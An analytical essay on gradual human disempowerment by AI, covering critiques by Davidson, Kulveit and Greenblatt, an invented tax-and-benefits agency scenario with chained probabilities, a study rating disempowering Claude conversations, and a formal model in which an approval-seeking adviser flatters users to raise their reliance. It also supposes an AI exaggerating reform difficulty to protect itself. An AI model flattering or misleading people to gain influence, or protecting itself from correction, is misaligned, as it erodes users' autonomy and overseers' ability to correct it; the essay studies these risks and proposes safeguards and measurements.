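In most of these pathways, powerful people lose something they would rather keep. For example, a woman who owns 30% of a company run entirely by AI can ask an honest and very capable AI whether her shares will still give her any control in thirty years. If it tells her that the company's current rules will leave its human owners with none, she can vote to change the rules, and the other owners have the same reason to vote with her. Presidents, ministers and generals can ask about their own positions. For everyone to lose control, each of these people must fail to ask, fail to get a true answer, or fail to act on it.

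### Who gets the money when nobody works

Davidson gives the fullest version of this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He agrees that people will stop earning wages, but argues that by default the income will go to whoever owns the machines, land and companies, and the owners are people. If wages make up 60% of a country's income before automation and owners receive the other 40%, owners receive 100% afterwards. People as a group still get everything, although anyone without savings gets nothing. Davidson therefore thinks Kulveit and colleagues needed to explain how AI systems would come to own capital, and he found little about this in their paper.

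One possible explanation is that AI-run companies could own it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of corporation for AI agents, accepts that successful ones would accumulate resources and that AI might end up controlling much of the economy, but argues that people would still vote and could regulate and tax these companies. Taxing them might even do less economic damage than taxing people, who work less when work pays less, because an AI may not want leisure. Davidson would want a person to ultimately own any such company unless there was strong evidence that its AI was deeply aligned.

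Davidson has not heard an account of gradual disempowerment that works without misaligned AI, leaves everyone powerless and is about as plausible as the more familiar dangers. He finds that the convincing accounts either rely on misalignment or end with a few people in charge. He guesses that everyone losing control despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. A defender of the paper objected that a risk can deserve attention without matching the largest ones, and Davidson qualified his claim. He said he had spent only a couple of days on the question, and that when he tried to argue the other side he found it more convincing than he had expected. His factor of ten is therefore best read as an informed first impression.

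Davidson also doubts that AI would stay only roughly aligned for long. Developers could set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If these systems were aligned enough to make progress, each generation would improve the next, and the later ones would presumably warn people about what was happening. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be ordinary misalignment. He allows that AI might stay only roughly aligned if working out what people would want on reflection remained hard however many researchers tried, or if developers knew how to make AI truthful and chose not to.

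Davidson expects that, because the process is gradual, people will understand it better as it happens and have powerful AI to help them respond, so he would leave much of the work until then. That is reasonable if waiting does little harm, but at the benefits agency the consequences of switching off the AI kept getting worse.

He adds that handing decisions to aligned AI might be good for people, who are often selfish and incompetent. He compares leaving big decisions to people with leaving them to a ten-year-old. Chin and colleagues offer some support, because under their definition humanity can keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI. They also cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who questions the usual assumption that having control is good and losing it is bad. Whether people could take back the decisions they have delegated therefore matters more than how many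 they have delegated.

### Self-interest without an agreement

Much of Davidson's optimism depends on a few leaders cooperating. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that they may not need to, because each shareholder, director or official gains by keeping their own power and can vote or give orders accordingly. He expects almost nobody to align a company's AI to the company's mission when they could align it to themselves, since choosing the mission would plainly mean giving up power. He doesn't object to AI making every business decision as long as people decide how to spend the profits. In his view, if an organisation did get out of human control, the rest of the world could take it to court, and at worst it would keep its own share of the world's resources.

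Greenblatt admits that the argument could fail if everyone's pursuit of power damaged everyone else so much that little was left for anyone, though he sees no plausible way for this to happen. One of the paper's defenders thinks that competition selects for leaders who care most about their immediate political survival and feel powerful even as they delegate more and more. They pursue their own interests, but over too short a period. The woman with 30% of the company might likewise approve a change each year that doubles her dividend but makes her vote slightly less important.

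Even if leaders were this short-sighted, the public might stop them. *Why do we need social singularity?* also objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers and include only the feedback that makes matters worse. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the workers whom AI threatens today are often skilled professionals who may be better at organising. Hollywood's writers went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. The paper also predicts that countries will respond differently. For example, the European Union may cushion job losses with social security, while China's Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI.

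Resistance doesn't always work. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and the machines stayed. According to the critique, people whose livelihoods depend on AI will probably form a rich and powerful bloc to defend it. But the critique's point about different countries is harder to answer, because a permanent loss of control for humanity has to happen in all the countries that matter, including those where the public fought back or the government moved slowly.

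### Property needs a state to protect it

Kulveit replies to Davidson that owners depend on a state to enforce their rights. This is already true, but the state's motives could change. A government that needs people's work and taxes has a reason not to take their savings, but sometimes does so anyway. In 2008, Argentina's government took over private pension funds worth about $30 billion and moved the savers into the state system, even though they could still work, strike and vote.

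*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a condition for when legal rights protect people from an AI that doesn't care about them. In simplified form, they do so only while

*D* + *C* > *s*,

where *D* is how much the AI depends on people, *C* is what a conflict would cost it, and *s* is the share of resources that people need. With invented values of 0.3 for *D*, 0.1 for *C* and 0.05 for *s*, people are safe. If the AI stops needing them and better weapons cut the cost of a conflict to 0.02, they aren't. An aligned AI wouldn't rob its principals, so the condition doesn't apply to it directly. It may apply to a government that commands obedient AI and no longer needs its citizens.

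But the people who run that government would still be in control. Insecure property explains how most owners could lose everything to a few officials, which is power concentration. A case needs a further step to explain how the officials lose control too.

Kulveit also doubts that ordinary investors could keep up with an economy changing so fast. Suppose listed companies make up 90% of a country's business wealth and grow by 5% a year, while private AI companies make up the other 10% and grow by 30%. After ten years, the listed companies' share is about 52%. Someone who owned a slice of every listed company would be 63% richer but would own a much smaller part of the economy. Davidson suggests having AI pick people's investments, but this would mainly help those legally allowed to buy into private companies.

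For everyone else, Davidson proposes that the government tax AI, give each citizen a lump sum to invest, and by law let people spend only the returns. With $200,000 each and a 5% return, everyone would get $10,000 a year without another transfer from the state. A government would have to deliberately confiscate the money to cut off this income, whereas it can let a yearly benefit shrink by doing nothing. But a later parliament could repeal the law, and it would have little financial reason not to.

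### When an office becomes a formality

British monarchs still have the legal power to refuse a bill that Parliament has passed, but the last to use it was Queen Anne, in 1708. Using it now on an ordinary tax bill would cause a constitutional crisis. Kulveit thinks presidents and chief executives who formally command AI could lose the practical use of their power in the same way, and go on signing whatever the system prepares.

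He believes that many leaders already serve their organisations in exchange for money, status and some power, mostly without noticing the bargain. A leader who breaks that bargain may not last. In September 2022 the British prime minister, Liz Truss, announced large tax cuts. Investors sold government bonds, and she abandoned most of the cuts and resigned within a month of the announcement. Her office allowed her to propose the policy, but it didn't give her the means to carry it out.

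The comparison with kings has a difficulty, because several of them lost their power through war and execution, as a reader of Davidson's notes pointed out. Another reader thinks that medieval kings never had as much power as they claimed. In this reader's view, they ruled with the consent of great landowners, who found a royal court useful for settling disputes, and when kings later tried to rule absolutely, they undermined the reason for having a king. On either account, other people wanted the power and took it, and it was also people, investors and politicians, who stopped Truss.

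An AI that doesn't seek power lacks the ambition seen in the British example, so that example shows only that people can keep a title after losing the power that came with it. It isn't evidence that all people could gradually lose power at once. If officials did let this happen, the most likely reason is that no single decision was large enough for them to resist. At the benefits agency, for example, each step made the department work better.

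### Advice that leaders ignore

Good advice doesn't help a leader who won't listen. On 17 June 1941, Soviet intelligence sent Joseph Stalin a report from a source in the German air force's headquarters, warning that Germany could attack at any moment. Although his own survival was at stake, Stalin dismissed the source as a spreader of disinformation, and Germany invaded five days later. A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* makes the general point by asking why political leaders so regularly appoint bad advisers or listen to them.

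Stalin's mistake became obvious within hours, though, and he stayed in power until he died in 1953. To lose control permanently, leaders would have to keep ignoring advice for decades, which is easier to imagine if nothing as dramatic as an invasion happens. Davidson concedes that AI advisers might not warn people forcefully enough about a future that is merely much worse than it could have been, rather than one in which everyone dies.

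An honest adviser might also be unable to help. Kulveit imagines a citizen who asks an AI whether people are losing control. The AI confirms it and says that the remedy is a massive reform of the government, but it won't explain how to achieve it, because doing so might be illegal and other AI systems that serve the government are watching. It offers advice on mental health instead. This would be an obstacle for the citizen, but a president could order the reform himself, so the example does little to explain why presidents would lose control.

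### What people reward in an adviser

Davidson suggests another way advice could fail in an objection to his own argument. Companies may know how to build truthful AI but find that customers prefer flattery, and governments may want AI that justifies what they are already doing. A company might not admit even internally that its AI flatters people, so its owners and staff would have no truthful AI to consult. A few people might still insist on the truth, but he supposes that they own less than 1% of the world's wealth and that everyone else takes their warnings as insults.

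He doesn't think this is very likely. AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to subjects where they can't. Employees would have strong reasons to want a truthful model and could keep one for their own use. The truthful minority could also have AI invest for them and keep their 1%, so some people would still control something. They might lose their influence anyway if a majority vote decided how to use the rest.

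There is now some evidence about which advice people like. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for the risk that the user would

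- come to believe something false, for example because the AI confirmed a delusion;
- adopt the AI's moral judgements in place of their own;
- let the AI make personal decisions for them, such as what to write to a partner.

The model's ratings were within one step of a person's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four steps.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), which would still be 76,000 cases in every 100 million conversations a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software. The researchers also found signs that harm had already happened. Users had adopted false beliefs or acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against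 their own values in 0.018%. Some in the second group had sent messages that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. The true numbers are probably higher, because people don't always come back to tell the AI what went wrong. Anthropic stresses that AI's influence on such personal matters is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

Users seemed to like the risky conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users had already adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only where people had made judgements or taken actions that didn't fit their values, probably because many of them had noticed and felt regret. Risky conversations also became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025,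 but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was due to changes in the AI, in its users, or in which users left ratings.

A company that trained AI to earn such ratings could therefore make it a worse adviser. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering answers, collected 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. The answers it picked were disempowering about as often as answers chosen without it. Training of this kind apparently neither encourages such answers nor eliminates them.

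These users were mostly discussing their private lives, and they all used one company's models, so the results are little direct evidence about heads of state. But they do suggest that a leader can't judge an adviser by how satisfied he feels. He could instead compare its past forecasts with what happened. That works for forecasts of next year's unemployment, but no adviser will have a track record of predicting who holds power thirty years ahead.

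### How an adviser gains influence as people stop checking

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, August 2026), a mathematical study of an adviser that can only talk, gives the example of a driver who asks an AI for directions. At first she compares them with a map. They are usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she can't find the way by herself. Although she was free to ignore the directions every day, over the year they came to determine where she drove.

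The model calls the share of a person's behaviour that simply follows the advice *ε*. From one round of advice to the next it changes by the rule

*ε*(next) = (1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*),

where *η* is how strongly the adviser's message encourages reliance and *δ* is how fast reliance fades. The adviser's reward is the user's approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, which leaves *η* at zero, or a slightly less useful and more flattering one. Flattery loses some approval now, but people who rely on an adviser approve more of whatever it says later.

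In Oberman's numerical example, a flattering message costs 0.1 points of approval at once and raises reliance by 0.01, which earns up to 0.01 points in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade, and the adviser values each round at 95% of the one before. If a session lasts 15 rounds, flattery in the first round has 14 rounds in which to pay off. The total is

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097,

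which is less than 0.1, so the best strategy is to be helpful throughout. With one more round the total is about 0.102, and flattery pays. If the relationship never ended, the adviser would do best to flatter for 64 rounds, until the person followed about 47% of its advice automatically, and then to answer normally. An adviser that valued each round at 99% of the last would stop at about 90%.

Inspectors who checked the messages one by one would find nothing wrong, since no single message has much effect. Oberman shows that two other safeguards help. A fixed limit on reliance, which the adviser can't change, limits how much control the person can lose from then on. Short sessions remove the adviser's reason to flatter, provided that reliance returns to zero between them. Neither safeguard undoes what the person has already done on the adviser's advice.

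Nobody has fitted this model to real people. It also leaves out that a good leader uses the information in advice to make a different plan. An aligned adviser might not care about approval, in which case it would have no reason to flatter anyone. But people can also come to rely on advice because it is good, as the driver did. Oberman points out that a kind adviser doesn't give people back their power to resist. A president who automatically follows 47% of the advice loses nothing while the adviser recommends exactly what he would have chosen anyway, but if the advice turned bad, he could be sure of getting his way only 53% of the time.

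This weakens the part of the objection that relies on leaders asking AI whether they are losing control. Asking is most useful early, while they can still judge the answer. A careful president could consult several companies' models in short sessions and regularly make some decisions without AI. But officials who use AI themselves would write any rule requiring this, which is why Oberman guarantees the limit only for a single relationship, not for a whole society.

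### An AI representative for everyone

Greenblatt recommends that people have AI representatives to look after their interests, and *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a similar idea among its remedies. Kulveit thinks they would help but wouldn't be enough, because companies and states have goals too. As an illustration, he supposes that individuals have 60% of the world's agency, or power to pursue goals, while companies and states have 20% each. He asks whether companies and states would also get AI representatives if every person did.

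Companies and states would very likely gain more from AI than individuals would, since they pay for most of it and could afford better systems. Suppose individuals start with 60 units of agency, and companies and states have 40. If AI makes each individual three times as effective and each company and state ten times as effective, individuals will have 60 × 3 = 180 units and companies and states will have 40 × 10 = 400. The individuals' share falls from 60% to about 31%, even though everyone can do more than before.

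Companies currently have to rely on human thinking. Someone who sues a large company will probably face better lawyers, but they are people, and she might outwit them. Kulveit expects her to lose if she has a cheap AI model and the company spends heavily on the best one. He isn't certain, because there is no good theory of how a difference in intelligence affects what two sides can get from each other. His research group tried to study this by having AI systems bargain, but had to cut almost all of this work for lack of money.

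Even if both sides have equally capable AI models, the contest might not be equal. A company loses information as it passes between thousands of employees, but copies of one AI with a shared goal could pass it on far more easily. The AIs representing ten thousand citizens would each have a different goal. A participant in the discussion replied that these representatives could still coordinate much better than people do if the citizens they represent share some values. This might greatly help the nine million people who depend on the benefits agency. Their representatives could compare decisions, find a pattern of wrongful refusals, and file a joint appeal overnight.

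Another participant proposed that the government give every citizen an equally capable representative, let these representatives debate in a kind of giant parliament with fixed rules, and ban more powerful private ones. Kulveit similarly concludes that people would need something like a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful. But a state that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to make that commitment, so citizens would have to secure it while they still had other means of pressure.

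The 60/20/20 split also doesn't show the owners and officials inside the companies and states. If a company's AI obeys its shareholders, the company's growing share of agency belongs to them, and Greenblatt's argument still holds. Kulveit's argument leads to everyone losing control only if the institution's AI serves the institution itself and the people who run the institution can't redirect the AI.

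### Questions for anyone making a case

To meet Sienicki and Sienicki's standard for permanent disempowerment even when people are well advised and want to keep power, a case should answer these questions.

- Who are the last people to lose control? It helps to name a position, such as the largest shareholder of the last company that people still direct. If the case can't say how that person loses control, it is a case about power concentration.
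- What did they ask their AI, and what did it tell them? They may have had no warning because the outcome was impossible to forecast, because companies sold them flattery, or because they had stopped checking. If the AI misled them, the case also has to explain in what sense it was aligned.
- If they did get a clear warning, what would it have cost them personally to act on it that year?
- Who decides how to spend the income from capital, and what stops the legal owners from taking that decision back?
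- Where does the power go when an office becomes a formality, if no person takes it and the AI doesn't want it?
- Why does the same thing happen in countries that automated slowly, or where the public resisted?
- Suppose a new generation of leaders understands everything that went wrong. Why can't they repair it within fifty years, with obedient AI to help them?

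## Building one case from start to finish

One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* challenged its authors to write a caricature, a simple story with plausible steps that ends with AI systems in power rather than a few shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. The reader had tried to write one and kept finding holes. For example, if people were starving while their country built golden statues of AI gods, why wouldn't some politician win an election by pointing this out?

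An author can use the pathway-and-barrier approach of Sienicki and Sienicki to build such a story and find its holes. The approach requires a separate argument for each link and a reason why each barrier would fail. Showing that officials hand most of their work to AI, for instance, doesn't show that they couldn't take it back. A single barrier that holds can stop the pathway, although people might still lose control by another route.

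*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also distinguishes between mechanisms already observed, plausible extrapolations, and claims about permanent outcomes, the last of which are furthest from direct evidence. It gives no probabilities.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a shorter chain of a hazard, an event and a consequence. For gradual loss of control, these are AI with general abilities, the displacement of human labour, and people's loss of autonomy. The short format makes many kinds of risk easy to compare, but the step from lost jobs to lost autonomy contains almost everything critics dispute, including taxes, welfare, property and elections.

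### What a case has to specify

The invented benefits agency can serve as the example, with one change. In 2031, three years after it starts to automate, the government merges it with the tax office to save money. A detailed case about it has to specify:

- The institution. This is a single national agency that collects taxes and pays benefits to nine million people.
- The principals. The minister and the agency's director can each overrule the AI or switch it off. Taxpayers and claimants can't.
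- Whom the AI serves. It pursues the purposes in the agency's founding law and obeys any lawful order from the minister or the director. It is honest, stops when told to and doesn't seek power, but it has no duty to keep people able to manage without it.
- Each actor's motive at each date. A minister who would gladly have kept 500 caseworkers in 2031 may not want to hire 5,000 in 2045.
- The barriers, such as a manual fallback, the off-switch, appeals, elections and courts.
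- Why each barrier fails. If elections don't help, the case has to say who won, what they ordered and what happened next.
- Why the loss is permanent. It isn't enough that nobody has repaired the agency by 2100.
- How the loss spreads. A country that can't change its tax rules may still control its courts and its army.

The table sets out the agency's story by date.

| Period | Who decides | What they want | Barrier that fails |
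|---|---|---|---|
| 2028–2038 | Ministers | Faster payments and lower staff costs | Laws and unions that protect human decision-making |
| 2038–2043 | The finance ministry | Savings this year | The manual fallback |
| 2043–2048 | The minister | No late payments before an election | The off-switch |
| 2048–2058 | Officials who approve rule changes | Good results on the agency's targets | Appeals and surveys |
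| 2058–2074 | Four governments in a row | Reform without a crisis during their own term | Elections, parliament and courts |
| After 2074 | Anyone who wants to rebuild the agency | Rules that people understand and can change | The knowledge and power to rebuild it |

### The tax and benefits agency, link by link

Each probability here is invented, and each assumes that the earlier links have already happened.

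By 2038 AI does nearly all of the agency's work, including drafting rules. Governments can lose experienced staff quickly even without AI to replace them. The American tax agency lost about a quarter of its workforce in the first half of 2025. The law might slow delegation to AI. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face purely automated decisions that seriously affect them, but it lets national laws make exceptions. AI progress might also stall. Suppose the probability of near-total delegation is 0.8.

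The agency then has a 0.7 probability of losing its manual fallback. The finance ministry cuts the last caseworkers, and nobody replaces their knowledge. In a model from MIT, AI that acts for people gives them less reason to learn, which also shrinks shared knowledge because each person's learning adds to it. Moderately accurate AI can still leave people better off in the model, but very accurate AI does more harm than good, and there is a tipping point in the amount of shared knowledge. Similarly, few students would study benefits law for agency jobs that no longer exist. This is only a model, though, and a cautious government might pay to keep some caseworkers.

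From 2043, ministers leave the AI running because stopping it would hurt the public more than its faults do. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, people's ability to intervene depends on seeing what the system is doing, tracing the problem to its source, having the authority to act, isolating the faulty part, and keeping essential services going by other means. The minister has the authority and the AI would stop at once, but she has no other way to pay pensions. She might still replace the AI one district at a time, or a scandal might be bad enough to justify an outage. The probability that no minister uses the switch is 0.6.

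Many people would be happy with such an agency as long as it did what they wanted. The next link, with a probability of 0.5, is that its decisions drift away from what citizens want. This can happen even if the AI doesn't change. Suppose the founding law tells the AI to pay accurately, prevent fraud and encourage people to work. By 2058 there may be few jobs left, and most citizens may want benefits without conditions, but the AI still cuts payments to people who haven't applied for enough jobs. Officials approve its rule changes each year because it meets its targets.

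Drift could also begin before the agency is fully automated. Sharma and colleagues expect that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If caseworkers who defer to AI clear twice as many claims as their colleagues, managers will get others to work the same way, even if the resulting decisions fit people's values less well.

The drift counts as a loss of control only if it goes against what most citizens want. If the agency treats a disabled minority badly and the majority doesn't mind, that is an injustice, but the voters haven't lost control.

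Between 2058 and 2074, four governments try to change the rules and fail. A politician can win an election by campaigning against the agency, but the AI then forecasts that her reform could delay payments for anywhere from zero to four million people. No one outside the agency can narrow that range, so she makes a small change and plans to do more after the next election. If each government had an independent one-in-three chance of succeeding, the chance that all four would fail is (2/3)^4, or about 0.2.

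That number is low partly because an honest AI adviser could help a minister plan the reform, and partly because democracies do correct agencies that mistreat people. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 after the tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and Australia ended Robodebt. But these examples may make correction look more reliable than it is, because they include only scandals that someone uncovered. In both countries, lawyers, journalists and officials could also still work out what had gone wrong.

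The last link is that people never regain control after 2074. If they had the same small chance of success every year, they would eventually succeed, so something has to rule out success before then. Let *r* be the yearly chance that people restore control, and *c* the yearly chance that something makes this impossible. If both stay constant, the probability that people never restore control is

*c* / (*r* + *c*).

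With *r* at 4.5% and *c* at 0.5%, this is 0.1. Once AI runs the courts and the police, a government might rule out restoration by protecting the agency's rules with a clause that nobody can amend.

History suggests that *r* is not tiny. Estonia was under Soviet rule for most of the period from 1940 to 1991, and it introduced its own currency within a year of regaining independence. However, Estonians had never stopped running their own offices, schools and factories.

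### Multiplying the probabilities

The probability of the whole chain is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.00336,

or about 0.3%. Since nobody has measured any of the six numbers, the result isn't a forecast. It is useful for finding out which links matter most.

| Link | Probability | Result if this link were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Near-total delegation | 0.8 | 0.42% |
| Fallback lost | 0.7 | 0.48% |
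| Switch unused | 0.6 | 0.56% |
| Decisions drift | 0.5 | 0.67% |
| Correction fails | 0.2 | 1.7% |
| Control never restored | 0.1 | 3.4% |

More evidence of delegation would barely change the result. Even if delegation, the loss of the fallback, disuse of the switch and drift were all certain, the total would be 2%. If those four kept their original values but correction and restoration were certain to fail, it would be about 17%. Someone who wants to show that the danger is serious should therefore concentrate on why reformers would fail and why nobody could succeed later. A government that wants to reduce the danger has more options because halving any of the six probabilities halves the total.

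The calculation also assumes that nothing makes several barriers fail together. Suppose auditors, courts, opposition parties and newspapers all check the agency with AI trained on the agency's own data. They may share its blind spots, which would make correction harder both before and after 2074. If this raises the probability that correction fails from 0.2 to 0.5, and the probability that people never restore control from 0.1 to 0.4, the total becomes

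0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.0336,

or about 3.4%, ten times as high as before. The rise from 0.1 to 0.4 would follow if *r* fell from 4.5% to 0.75% while *c* stayed the same. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that protections that appear separate may fail together if they rely on the same sources of information.

The 3.4% figure assumes that the checkers share a blind spot. If there is only a 30% chance that they do, the total is 0.3 × 3.36% + 0.7 × 0.336%, or about 1.2%. Averaging each probability separately and then multiplying the averages would give only 0.9%, because that method ignores how earlier failures change the later probabilities. If four governments have already failed, the chance that the checkers share a blind spot rises from 30% to about 52%, which makes restoration less likely.

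Nate Silver's forecast for the 2016 Republican nomination shows how badly this can go wrong. In August 2015 he divided Donald Trump's path to the nomination into six stages and put his overall chance at about 2%, roughly the chance of winning six coin tosses in a row. Trump won. Whatever helped him through one stage probably helped him through the next, so the stages were less independent than coin tosses.

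Joseph Carlsmith used a similar method in his report on power-seeking AI. He multiplied six conditional probabilities to get about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Such figures are hard to compare unless they describe the same outcome. David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. He counts takeovers by misaligned AI as doom, and also a future in which humanity dies out but AI systems flourish. If he thought such a future was valuable, his estimate would fall to 5% or 10%.

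### From one agency to a whole society

Even if people lost control of the agency forever, they might still govern the rest of the country. Suppose they would lose control of the whole country only if they lost control of ten central institutions, including parliament, the courts, the police and the electoral commission. If they had a 3.4% chance of losing each one, independently of the others, the chance of losing all ten would be about two in a quadrillion.

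A common cause could make losing all ten institutions far more likely. If there were a 5% chance of something that made each loss 80% likely, the chance of losing all ten would be at least 0.05 × 0.8^10, or about 0.5%. Almost all the risk to the country would come from that common cause, so anyone building a case about a whole society has to identify it. It could be a single supplier whose AI runs most of the institutions, or a law that sets the same targets for all of them and forbids interruptions.

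Failures can also spread from one institution to another. The housing office uses the agency's income records, courts use them to set fines, and banks use them to approve mortgages. Reformers may then be unable to change the tax rules without disrupting all three. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that similar failures in several places don't prove that one caused another. An author who claims that the loss spread has to show what passed between the institutions and why nobody stopped it, for example by having the housing office keep its own copy of the records.

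Institutions that can repair others matter most. A parliament that still works can repair the tax agency by writing a simpler tax law, paying for new caseworkers and appointing a director who wants them. The case therefore needs a reason why members of parliament, too, can no longer judge the laws they pass. For instance, they might have stopped employing people who can draft a bill, so that every alternative they consider comes from the same AI.

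*Why do we need social singularity?* describes the political end point of such accounts as a techno-bureaucratic state that is effective but no longer lets citizens take part in governing. If that happened in one country, outsiders could still help its people. The International Monetary Fund, for example, already sends experts to help governments build tax agencies. For all of humanity to lose control, those experts would have to be gone too, or the country's government would have to keep them out and be powerful enough to impose its system on everyone else.

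### Common faults in a case

A writer can introduce misalignment into a case without noticing. If the agency's AI exaggerated the difficulty of reform to protect itself, the story would be about deceptive AI. One way to check is to replace the AI in each scene with an honest, obedient official and ask whether the scene still works. A scene that needs every forecast to make reform look too hard would fail, because an honest forecaster makes mistakes in both directions. The agency's case passes because it doesn't need biased forecasts. The AI has decades of data about the existing rules and none about the new ones, so it is unsure what reform would do, and a cautious minister avoids the uncertainty by leaving the rules as they are.

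Phrases such as "society becomes dependent" or "the system resists reform" are another warning sign, because they leave out who did what. Chin and colleagues accept that a group can set goals, but only if it has some way to decide on them. A parliament can vote and a board can give orders, but a society as a whole has no such procedure. Naming an office for every decision fixes the problem. "Society chose efficiency" could become "the finance minister cut the fallback budget in 2041, and parliament approved it by 12 votes". Readers can then ask what would have changed those votes.

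If a case has no dates, its author can rely on a barrier having failed before it fails. The author might write that in 2043 no caseworkers remain and robot police suppress protests, while assuming elsewhere that robot police don't exist until 2060. That would leave voters, strikers and human police officers seventeen years to act. Putting every event on one timeline shows such gaps. Dates also show when a motive lasts too long, as when a minister still worries about an election twenty years after she retired.

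Authors often claim that a loss is permanent when they have shown only that recovery would be difficult. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not regain control. AI systems that were in charge would have to decide to give power back, people might lack the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many decisions would be complex and costly. The first reason doesn't apply to the agency, whose AI would obey an order to hand back its work. The other two do apply, but people can learn the skills and save the money, so a case that relies on those reasons has to explain why they never do.

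Authors can also miscount pathways that overlap or affect one another. The agency's story is mainly about dependence, but it also involves law and perhaps competition. If an author gives each of three pathways a 2% probability, the chance that at least one happens is about 5.9% if they are independent, but only 2% if all three describe the same story. Counting the agency under both dependence and law would overstate the risk. Pathways can also make one another more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest, for example, that competitive pressure may weaken safeguards. Listing the combinations that could happen is safer than adding up eight separate numbers.

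### What to measure at the agency

Officials who wanted to know whether the agency was following this pathway could track four indicators. The readings in the table are invented.

| Indicator | 2030 | 2043 | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decisions that officials overrule | 4% | 0.05% | The AI makes fewer mistakes |
| Time to restore manual work | 3 weeks | 2 years | A reliable spare system makes manual work unnecessary |
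| Government revenue from human labour | 50% | 20% | Automated companies earn more, and everyone is richer |
| Appeals that citizens win | 40% | 4% | The agency gets more decisions right the first time |

Every reading has both a harmless explanation and a worrying one, so the agency needs tests that can tell them apart. For vetoes, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending reviewers cases they ought to flag and seeing whether they do. Suppose reviewers catch 10% of the planted errors and also overrule 40 real ones in a year. If real errors are about as hard to spot, the AI made around 400, and about 360 got through. If the reviewers had caught 90% of the planted errors, the same 40 vetoes would suggest only about 44 real errors, and the veto rate would be low because the AI made few errors.

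A commenter on that post points out that the test may miss failures that come from the institution. A reviewer might spot an error but say nothing for fear of legal liability, or report it to a manager who takes a year to respond. The agency should therefore record what happened after each planted error, including how long it took someone to fix it.

The minister's switch is practical to use only if the agency can restore manual work in time. The week-long drill in one district would help the agency estimate how long it would take to staff the others. Officials need a warning while they can still respond. If the agency could manage for six months by repeating last month's payments, officials should act well before the time needed to restore manual work reaches six months. If it has already reached two years, repeating payments would not cover the gap, although officials could still start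 training people.

The share of revenue from human labour shows how much the government needs its citizens' work. In the average OECD country, personal income taxes and social security contributions supply about half of tax revenue. Some of the income tax is paid on investment income, so the agency would have to subtract that part. A government could also keep the share high by raising taxes on workers, which would hardly give them more influence.

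Appeal rates are especially easy to misread. In recent years, claimants have won about two-thirds of appeals to British tribunals over the main disability benefit for working-age adults. This suggests both that many of the original decisions were wrong and that claimants had an effective way to challenge them. If the success rate fell to 4%, the decisions might have improved, or appeals might have become less effective. To find out which, a panel of people with no connection to the agency could decide a random sample of claims again, including claims that were never appealed. If the panel disagreed with 30% of the decisions while tribunals overturned only 4% of those appealed, appeals would no longer be protecting people from wrong decisions.

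### Attempts to measure disempowerment more widely

Many tests for loss of control check for bad behaviour by AI. Chin and colleagues, for example, describe seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. The agency's AI could show none of these while citizens lost control of the agency.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, therefore measure who can decide. They note that no widely accepted measure exists. Theirs is based on decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle a question if they agree. They count these coalitions, find the size of the smallest ones, and check how many of the members are human.

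Suppose five officials approve the agency's rules by majority vote. Any three of them can decide, so there are ten smallest groups that can decide, all human. If two AI systems join the panel with one vote each, a majority becomes four out of seven. There are now 35 smallest groups, and only five are entirely human. If three officials then retire and nobody replaces them, the remaining two can't decide anything without an AI's vote.

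Moon and Boudreaux's model reaches its end state when a single smallest group decides everything. That group could be one human dictator, so its size means little unless we also know who is in it. The model also covers agenda control, in which AI influences which options reach the voters, and which we would miss if we only counted votes. At the agency, the officials might all be human and free to choose, but only among three drafts the AI had written.

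RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one AI handles. Trends in these measures matter more than single readings, because each act of delegation may be sensible by itself. RAND's researchers also recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which the agency would do by running a drill.

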